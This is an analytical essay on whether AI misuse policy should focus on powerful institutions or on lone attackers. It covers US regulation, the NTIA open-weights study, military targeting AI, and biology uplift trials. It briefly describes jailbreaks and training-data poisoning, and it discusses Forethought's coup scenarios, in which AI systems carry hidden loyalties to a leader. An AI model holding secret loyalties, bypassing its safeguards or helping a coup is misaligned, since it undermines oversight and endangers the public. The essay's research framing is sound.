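# Should AI misuse policy target powerful institutions rather than lone malicious actors?

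## The two kinds of misuser and the rules that reach each

AI misuse is harm that people deliberately do with an AI system, or a use of one that violates someone's rights. The term excludes accidents and cases where a system acts against its operators' wishes. People who work on AI policy disagree about who the main misuser is. Civil-rights campaigners and scholars of AI ethics usually mean governments, police forces, armies and large companies. Researchers who study biological weapons or threats to human survival usually mean terrorists and other attackers without state backing. This disagreement matters because a rule that stops a terrorist may do nothing to restrain a police force.

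Institutional misuse is misuse by a state, police force, military or company, and it is often lawful where it happens. A police department might feed years of arrest records into forecasting software and send patrols wherever the software predicts crime. If officers over-policed one neighborhood in the past, forecasts based on those records will send them back there and residents will face more stops, quite possibly without anyone in the department breaking a law.

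A lone or non-state attacker is an individual or small group outside government, such as a terrorist, criminal or abuser. One example is someone who downloads a free image generator, adjusts it with a few photographs of a former partner and posts the resulting fake nudes. Another would be someone who used a chatbot to help build a pathogen, the case that most worries biosecurity researchers.

### Which tools reach whom

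Most people use large AI models through a company's website or programming interface. The company runs the model on its own computers and can see users' inputs and the model's outputs. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

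The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the effects of such a release in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can cheaply retrain the model on new data, whether to adapt it to a minority language or to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. The developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can keep patient records in-house and an attacker can work unobserved.

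Access control means limiting who may use a model or a capability. It includes keeping the weights private, checking customers' identities, and staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Developers also write usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do, and train models to refuse some requests. These measures work on outsiders who need a company's model. An extremist with a laptop cannot train a leading model, so he has to use one from a company that can check his identity, refuse his request, monitor his account and close it. Some users get around refusals by sharing "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. A company that runs its own model can respond to a jailbreak, but NTIA found that the same countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

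An army that owns a model, by contrast, doesn't need an account with anyone. A police department that buys one easily passes the identity check, which is meant to let verified customers like it through. A usage policy can still formally restrict the department, but only as far as the developer is willing to lose the sale. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic have openly fought over a developer's power to set such restrictions.

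Rules can reach institutions in other ways, through their budgets, legal identities and named officials. A ban on a particular use applies no matter who built the software. Procurement rules attach conditions to public money. Courts can hear claims from people an agency has harmed, and federal prosecutors in the United States can charge officials who deprive someone of rights "under color of law". Treaties, sanctions and export controls can be used to constrain foreign states. Few of these measures would deter an anonymous attacker who already plans to commit murder. Their weakness against institutions is that the enforcer and the misuser may be parts of the same government.

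A tool suited to one kind of misuser sometimes reaches the other. Access control, for example, catches agents of a state when they sign up as ordinary customers. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers affiliated with foreign states who were using ChatGPT, and credited this partly to having kept the model closed. But NTIA also inferred from the episode that such attackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

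The two concerns conflict over whether to publish a model's weights. Keeping them private hinders attackers, but it also lets the developer, and any government that can command or pay it, decide who can use and inspect the technology. Publishing them lets academics audit a model for racial bias without the company's permission and lets small firms build on it, but it also lets the abuser with the image generator use it without the developer's restrictions. Institutions can misuse open models too. NTIA warned that rival states could adapt American open models for target recognition, drone swarms and intelligence work without any developer being able to see it.

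### Both aims in one government: US policy from 2022 to 2024

The Biden administration pursued both kinds of misuser at once, using separate instruments.

Its civil-rights work began in October 2022 with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of protections for people subject to automated decisions. The White House offered it to project managers as a design checklist and to legislators as material they could write into law, but it was not binding. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's Blueprint*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, noted that it had no enforcement body and called its exemption for law enforcement perhaps its greatest limitation. The exemption is a serious gap in a text about institutional power, since police use of facial recognition was already one of the most disputed uses of AI.

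A year later President Biden gave part of the Blueprint legal effect inside the government. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order listed candidate practices drawn from the Blueprint and a federal risk-management framework, including consulting the public, checking for discriminatory effects, telling people that an agency is using AI on them, and giving them a human to appeal to.

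OMB issued the rules on March 28, 2024, as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt the minimum practices for each covered use, stop the use, or get a one-year extension or a waiver. They also had to complete an impact assessment before using such a system. In it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, they had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, identify its risks, and judge the quality of the data behind it. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, gave the example of travelers' right to opt out of facial recognition at airport security.

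These obligations bound the government itself, but they did not cover its most powerful parts. The memo excluded the intelligence agencies, and Biden's order left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum. On criminal justice, the order asked the Attorney General to report within a year on sentencing, police surveillance, crime forecasting and similar uses, and to recommend best practices, but it did not prohibit any of these uses. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the OMB memo an important step, "but only a step", because harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked.

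Other sections of the same order dealt with attackers by regulating private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing standards existed, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

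The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Critics fault this threshold for tracking size rather than harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days.

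Other provisions covered companies an attacker might buy from. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computers to train a large model, and requiring foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Officials also had to design a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA, covering both the sequences and the buyers. Scientists with federal life-science grants would then have to buy from suppliers that followed it. Another section ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

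None of this required a developer to withhold a model. The government wanted to know what companies were building and left the question of open weights to a study.

### NTIA's verdict on open weights

NTIA published that study in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. The agency counted only marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and older technology.

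NTIA judged that no model available in 2024, open or closed, gave would-be CBRN attackers any uplift over information already on the internet, and that they would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It warned that better multi-step reasoning could change this judgment, and later models have improved in this way. NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing was the most likely near-term problem.

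Its firmest finding was that open image models had measurably worsened the production of child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people, beyond what closed models or photo-editing software had made possible. One of the models responsible, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, but Biden's order had defined the models under study as having at least tens of billions. The policy therefore excluded models behind the best-documented harm from attackers.

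There were civil-rights arguments both for and against open weights. A company can remove an open model's protections against bias and then use it in lending, health care or criminal sentencing with little oversight. But civil-rights groups have long tested for discrimination themselves, and open weights let them continue. Commercial users also face the same anti-discrimination law whether their model is open or closed. NTIA asked for more research, but its method limited what it could find, because a harm that arises equally from open and closed models does not count as marginal. The method would also exclude a police force's misuse of a closed commercial product.

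NTIA was more skeptical than advocates of open models tend to be about how much openness would affect market power. Freely available model weights help small firms build applications, but NTIA thought they were unlikely to change much among the companies that train the most advanced models, because those companies would still have the computing power and skilled staff. It noted that Meta expected to spend over $7 billion in 2024 on AI chips alone, while the planned national research computing program had requested $2.6 billion over six years. It added that free weights might even create an appearance of competition while a few firms set the standards and benefit from volunteers' unpaid work.

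NTIA then compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. A ban would also have prevented the outside research that could settle that question. It could not have affected models already in circulation or stopped developers abroad, and some commenters thought it would violate the First Amendment. NTIA thought many of the risks were easier to address in other ways, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

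The plan was to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if one was crossed. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open ones tend to match them within months or years, an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway". A grid in the appendix illustrates how officials might decide. If a model let a hobbyist make a weapon from lightly regulated supplies, they could restrict the model, restrict the supplies, or put controls on customized versions of closed models. If the supplies were already tightly regulated, they could only restrict models. The grid is NTIA's only fully worked case, and it covers a domestic attacker rather than a police force or an army.

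NTIA acknowledged that monitoring may reveal a model's dangers only after someone has released it, when nobody can take it back. It also wrote that the US government was not yet equipped to do this monitoring.

### Federal rules in December 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. He also ordered the OMB rules revised, over the objections of a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), and OMB replaced them that April. His June 2026 order invites developers to let the government examine powerful models before wider release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the selection of models depends on their cyber capabilities. Six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in a White House accord in September 2026, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign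 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this accord is also voluntary. Three major frontier-AI proposals are before Congress, but none has become law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026).

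## The case for targeting states, militaries, police and companies

The case for targeting institutions rests mostly on what they already do. A police force or an army can apply one piece of software to everyone in a city or a war zone. A customer can stop using a chatbot, but people subject to police forecasting software can't opt out of it, and they often never learn that software was involved. They may also have no crime to report, because the institution usually acts with legal authority.

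Critics of institutions define misuse by rights rather than by law. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) say that governments and companies misuse AI when they train chatbots to censor or mislead in ways that violate internationally recognized human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. A government can do both without breaking any of its own laws.

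### Police forecasts and military watchlists

Some of the earliest evidence for the argument came from predictive policing. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that used crime reports to predict each day where and when crimes would happen. In 2021 the news outlets The Markup and Gizmodo found that the software's predictions for 38 US cities disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

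The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) then checked whether the predictions came true in Plainfield, New Jersey. Reporters took 23,760 predictions from 2018 and removed 129 for locations that officers had visited, since a patrol might have deterred a crime. They counted each remaining prediction as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime there during the same shift, which lasted more than eleven hours. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions were correct, a success rate below half a percent. For burglaries, the rate was 0.1 percent. The software made about 80 predictions a day for a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day.

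This is good evidence that a police department bought a tool that didn't work, but weaker evidence that the tool hurt anyone. Plainfield officials said they never used it to direct patrols, and none of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that came from a prediction. Crime reports miss more than half of all crimes, so the true success rate may have been somewhat higher. Such forecasts are dangerous when departments follow them. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

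In Gaza, the Israeli army has used surveillance data to choose whom to kill. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes profiles of as many as 37,000 Palestinians, with photographs, videos, phone numbers and social media data. Software matched people by face and gait. A system called Lavender drew on data Israel had collected over many years, and another, called Where's Daddy?, detected when a person was in a particular place. Gazans could not refuse the collection, most of which took place before the war.

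### "Mind the Gap"

Armies already use AI this way, yet much early AI policy concerned terrorists with chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) blame this on a preoccupation with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

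Some officials fear that a general-purpose model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, a risk that Khlaaf and her co-authors call hypothetical. To identify dangerous models and keep them from attackers, these officials have settled on reporting thresholds based on computing power and limits on publishing model weights. Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that neither measure does anything about ISTAR, the military's intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

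The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order was so high that almost no model at the time reached it. Developers had also matched the performance of large models using much less computing power. A model that an army builds for one task, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage, can outperform a general model and still be too small to reach the threshold. Limits on releasing weights also fail, because an army can use a commercial model whether or not its weights are public, and an adversary who can only query a closed model may still recover some of its training data or train a copy on its answers.

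One proposal is for regulators to focus on data instead. Export controls already cover many of the chips and much of the software behind AI, and one system differs from another in what it has learned. Commercial models learn partly from personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. An intelligence officer can use the same information to identify someone and find out whom they know. In 2024 Biden restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", but the restriction didn't cover models trained on that data. Developers also can't reliably remove a person's data from a trained model, and some attempts have made the deleted data easier to reconstruct.

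Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models, and militaries to keep their AI separate from those models. Separation would also protect militaries, since an enemy can plant malicious text on websites that commercial developers use for training. Khlaaf and colleagues would also require militaries to document where every part of a system came from, and would limit government purchases of data that officials would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

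The paper's diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy. Its main evidence of harm comes from three Israeli systems, Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel. None of them is a general-purpose commercial model, as the authors acknowledge, and Israel supplied them with its own surveillance data, so cleaning up commercial training data would not have stopped them. The paper also goes too far in calling limits on publishing model weights futile. Copying a model through its answers takes effort and gives an imperfect result, whereas published weights give everyone the whole model at once. Such limits may still be worth having if they stop a terrorist, even if they don't stop armies.

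The evidence that militaries use commercial models has grown stronger since 2024, when it consisted mostly of sales pitches and proposals. Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that by 2026 the Pentagon had confirmed it was using Anthropic's model Claude for targeting, through the Maven system sold by the software company Palantir.

### The kill chain and the Minab school

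The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of how AI is used in each step. It follows a fictional man named Christo. An algorithm flags trucks at a disused community center, and a phone enters the area and sends a text. No translator is on duty, so the analyst trusts a machine translation containing the words "launching soon". Records link the phone to Christo, and a scoring system rates him seven out of ten, enough to class him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips some of it and confirms.

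Each program relies on the one before it, so errors can build up. If five steps were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 percent of the time. Airwars wrote its story to illustrate this problem, and the story isn't evidence of how often it happens. As a real example, Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that an Israeli translation tool had confused an Arabic word for a payment with "payload" and put people on a target list, but that someone caught the mistake.

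Better figures are hard to get. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. He found that civilian harm rose afterward and saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. His findings weaken claims that AI has made targeting more precise, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. The military may not know either, since a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

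The same uncertainty surrounds the worst known case. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, attributed the strike to old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays those findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was only one of the causes.

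Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's report because a person can approve a bad recommendation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). If the strike was a mistake, it counts as misuse only if relying on the software in this way violated the victims' rights. A UN mission has cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

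### Campaigns for a ban, and the militaries' reply

Campaigners have pursued a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most governments support one. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states midway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

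UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty collapsed on November 21 over Russian objections. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties act by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says delegates agreed only to work by consensus on an instrument that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny had earlier reported that the United States was also trying to block binding rules.

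Even a successful treaty might not cover Maven, because a human approves its targets. Khlaaf calls this distinction superficial, since people under time pressure tend to accept what software recommends. Landes's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* summarizes broader demands from more than 200 civil-society groups led by Access Now and Amnesty International. The groups want governments to disclose how they use AI in current wars and to stop using it to generate or rank targets. They also want binding duties on technology companies.

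Military leaders answer that AI speeds up analysis and leaves the choice to people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said humans would always decide what to shoot, while AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that the goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Real human review at that rate is possible with enough staff. Giving each decision the three minutes that Christo's analyst had would keep fifty people busy without a break. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon had instead cut staff before Minab.

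Much military AI has nothing to do with choosing targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives training, translation and logistics as examples, and notes that the US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites over 200 uses. A ban on all military AI would cover these uses too. Still, the "payload" error shows that a translation tool can become part of a targeting system.

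### AI-enabled coups

Some researchers on catastrophic AI risk have also come to see powerful institutions as a threat, for a different reason. Rulers have always needed other people, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI systems able to replace all these people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. The paper was written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

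They describe three routes:

- **AI loyal to leaders.** During a crisis, officials rush to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so they carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which passes it on until the army buys one.
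- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack military systems. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

All three depend on AI much more capable than 2025 systems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone they were secretly loyal to, but might soon gain both.

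Forethought wants developers to prohibit help with coups in their models' instructions and government contracts, and to let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. It says security measures should apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can command enough of it to take power. Finally, it wants developers to share their best capabilities with several independent groups. This is a compromise between secrecy and open weights, because a legislature or an outside auditor could use a powerful model without a terrorist getting it too.

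A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first remove these safeguards. Proponents accept this, but reply that no single person could remove some of them, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no opportunity arises. A harder problem is that warning about coups could make one more likely. A president who believes that a rival party or an AI company could take over has a reason to act first, perhaps by putting allies in charge of the leading labs or by rushing to build stronger systems. Proponents hope for early agreement, arguing that anyone who doesn't know who would win should want protection from everyone, but this argument is weakest with a leader who already expects to win.

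### Open weights and authoritarian rivals

Advocates of open-weight models also fear concentrated power, but they want to give everyone the technology. If anyone can run a leading model, no company or government can decide alone who may use it or what it will say. In China, for example, the internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. Ball and Hackemann write that about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also describe changes to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, after Musk publicly disagreed with its answers. Ball and Hackemann's own proposals include competition among many models and better audits.

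Publishing a model's weights doesn't prevent censorship. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, trains them to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But outsiders can retrain a published model to discuss it, which they can't do with a closed one.

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, West and Whittaker replied to the open-weight argument that a few large companies still control the computing power and data needed to build the next model. NTIA gave a similar reply a year later. This reply works better for corporate power than for state power. Even a dissident who could never train a model herself gains something from having one that the government can't switch off, though the police can download it too.

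US national security thinkers accept that states can misuse AI, but they see authoritarian states as the main danger. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued in its 2021 final report that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. On this view, restraining democratic armies could give an advantage to less scrupulous governments.

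Evidence from Uganda supports the concern about authoritarian states. Police there said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists feared political abuse, according to Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The Chinese company Huawei supplied the technology, but Segun and colleagues see both American and Chinese companies as a threat to African countries' control over their own technology. They also complain that debates about AI safety have largely left Africans out. A policy of staying ahead also gives democratic armies a reason to hurry. In 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said America would win the race by becoming "an AI-first warfighting force across all domains".

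## The case for targeting lone and non-state attackers

People who want policy to focus on lone and non-state attackers argue that these attackers are harder to deter than institutions. Voters can remove a government, a court can order a police force to stop, and an army's enemies can threaten to retaliate, but none of this deters someone who acts anonymously or expects to die in the attack. They add that there are many potential attackers, and that one successful attack with the wrong technology could kill a very large number of people.

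The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have worked it out, and any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people probably would have, some from hatred or delusion and others just to see what happened. He calls people who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly the "apocalyptic residual".

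This group can matter even if it is tiny. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If 1,000 people can make it, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1 percent, but if 10 million can, about ten of them would. Threats of punishment don't work on these people, so the remaining option is to limit how many people can make the weapon.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to build. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, he thinks someone would probably destroy civilization within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

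Bostrom treats powerful states as a separate problem. Few states could start a nuclear war, so a motive that only one actor in a million has is not very alarming among them. They become dangerous when ordinary self-interest favors mass destruction, for example when each side fears that the other will strike first. Better ways of settling disputes could reduce that danger, but they would not stop a nihilist who could make a weapon of mass destruction in a laboratory.

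Bostrom leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His general remedy includes constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which would alarm anyone worried about powerful institutions. He also lists milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Access control for AI resembles these milder measures, and its supporters can argue that modest limits now would make harsh policing less likely later.

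Targeting non-state attackers may also be more practical, because governments that refuse to restrain their own armies may still agree to restrain terrorists. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan warns that small groups without expertise may gain abilities that only advanced militaries used to have. He wants the United States and China to set common limits on what models will reveal about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons, so that attackers can't pick the laxer country's model. He also proposes that the two countries set up a crisis hotline and share information about people who try to misuse AI.

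### Are weak or powerful actors more likely to succeed?

Most potential attackers may be incapable of carrying out an attack, so their large number doesn't by itself make them the main threat. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare them with powerful actors. In the model, a biological attack is a chain of steps from intention to release, and an actor must pass every step. Actors' power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve that is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty.

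A simplified example with invented figures shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.3 probability of passing any given step, and one powerful actor has a 0.9 probability. For each group, the expected number of successes is the number of actors times the probability of passing one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Illustrative case | 1,000 weak actors | One powerful actor |
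|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| Three steps | 27 | 0.73 |
| Ten steps, with AI raising the weak actors' chance from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

In a ten-step attack, the powerful actor is the more likely source, despite being outnumbered a thousand to one. With these figures, weak actors are the more likely source if the attack takes six steps or fewer. AI could reduce the number of steps by doing some for the user, or it could make every step easier. In the last row, AI adds only 0.2 to the weak actors' chance of success at each step, but over ten steps this multiplies their expected successes by about 165.

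Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their fuller model. If a biological event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors could quickly overtake them as an attack came to require fewer steps. This supports a focus on lone attackers less than Bostrom's argument does, because states and other well-resourced actors remain the likelier source while the work is long and difficult. Nelson has since written, in an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and organized terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes the article with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

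The model also shows that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that by far the hardest step is finding out whether a new organism would spread outside a laboratory. Spread depends mostly on the surrounding environment, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's design, however good their AI is. Only a large, well-funded program could do the testing, and it would leave traces that intelligence agencies could look for. Montague therefore thinks that access controls on large numbers of scientists do damage for little benefit.

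If he is right, much of the case for keeping AI models away from amateurs fails, at least for global catastrophes. But his estimate that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones is based on reasoning rather than measurement. His argument also covers only new organisms that could spread across the world, and an attack could kill thousands of people without using one.

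### Trials of AI help in biology

The probabilities in the chain are unknown, but researchers can measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, with some safety filters off, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

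Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Within the margin of error, AI's effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group appeared to make more partial progress, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range included no benefit. Three independent gains of that size would multiply to about 2.7, but the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3. Gains in a real laboratory may therefore compound less than in the simple chain, perhaps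 because the same able people tend to succeed at every task.

The result surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, to predict it. Their median guess was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent. After learning the result, the median respondent lowered the estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The survey defined a large outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and it counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Respondents said a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent.

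AI has helped beginners much more with work done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and about 17 percent with it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the novices were still wrong most of the time. But trained biologists also found the problems hard, and novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more.

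Almost 90 percent of participants in one study reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses from AI models, despite the models' safeguards. This is a reason not to rely on them. Keeping a model's weights private offers less protection if its developer can't make it refuse such requests.

These two studies could both be right if hands-on skill is the main obstacle, since a chatbot can answer questions but can't do the lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explains only part of the result. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key part of the plan right, of whom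 12 then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could work. The success rate at the bench for people with a workable plan could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21, and bad advice from the models was partly to blame for the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to newer models, but their report doesn't show how many more beginners would succeed with them. Brent and McKelvey had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial gives reason to doubt that models could do this for most beginners in 2025.

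A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift among experienced biologists. They can already complete many of the steps that stop beginners, so even modest help with a few remaining steps could matter more for them.

### Marginal risk and the cost of waiting

Defenders of open-weight models say that evidence like this is too weak to justify restrictions. The most systematic version of their argument is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some of its 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Like the NTIA report that followed it, the paper judges open models by marginal risk. It breaks the assessment of any threat into six steps:

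1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
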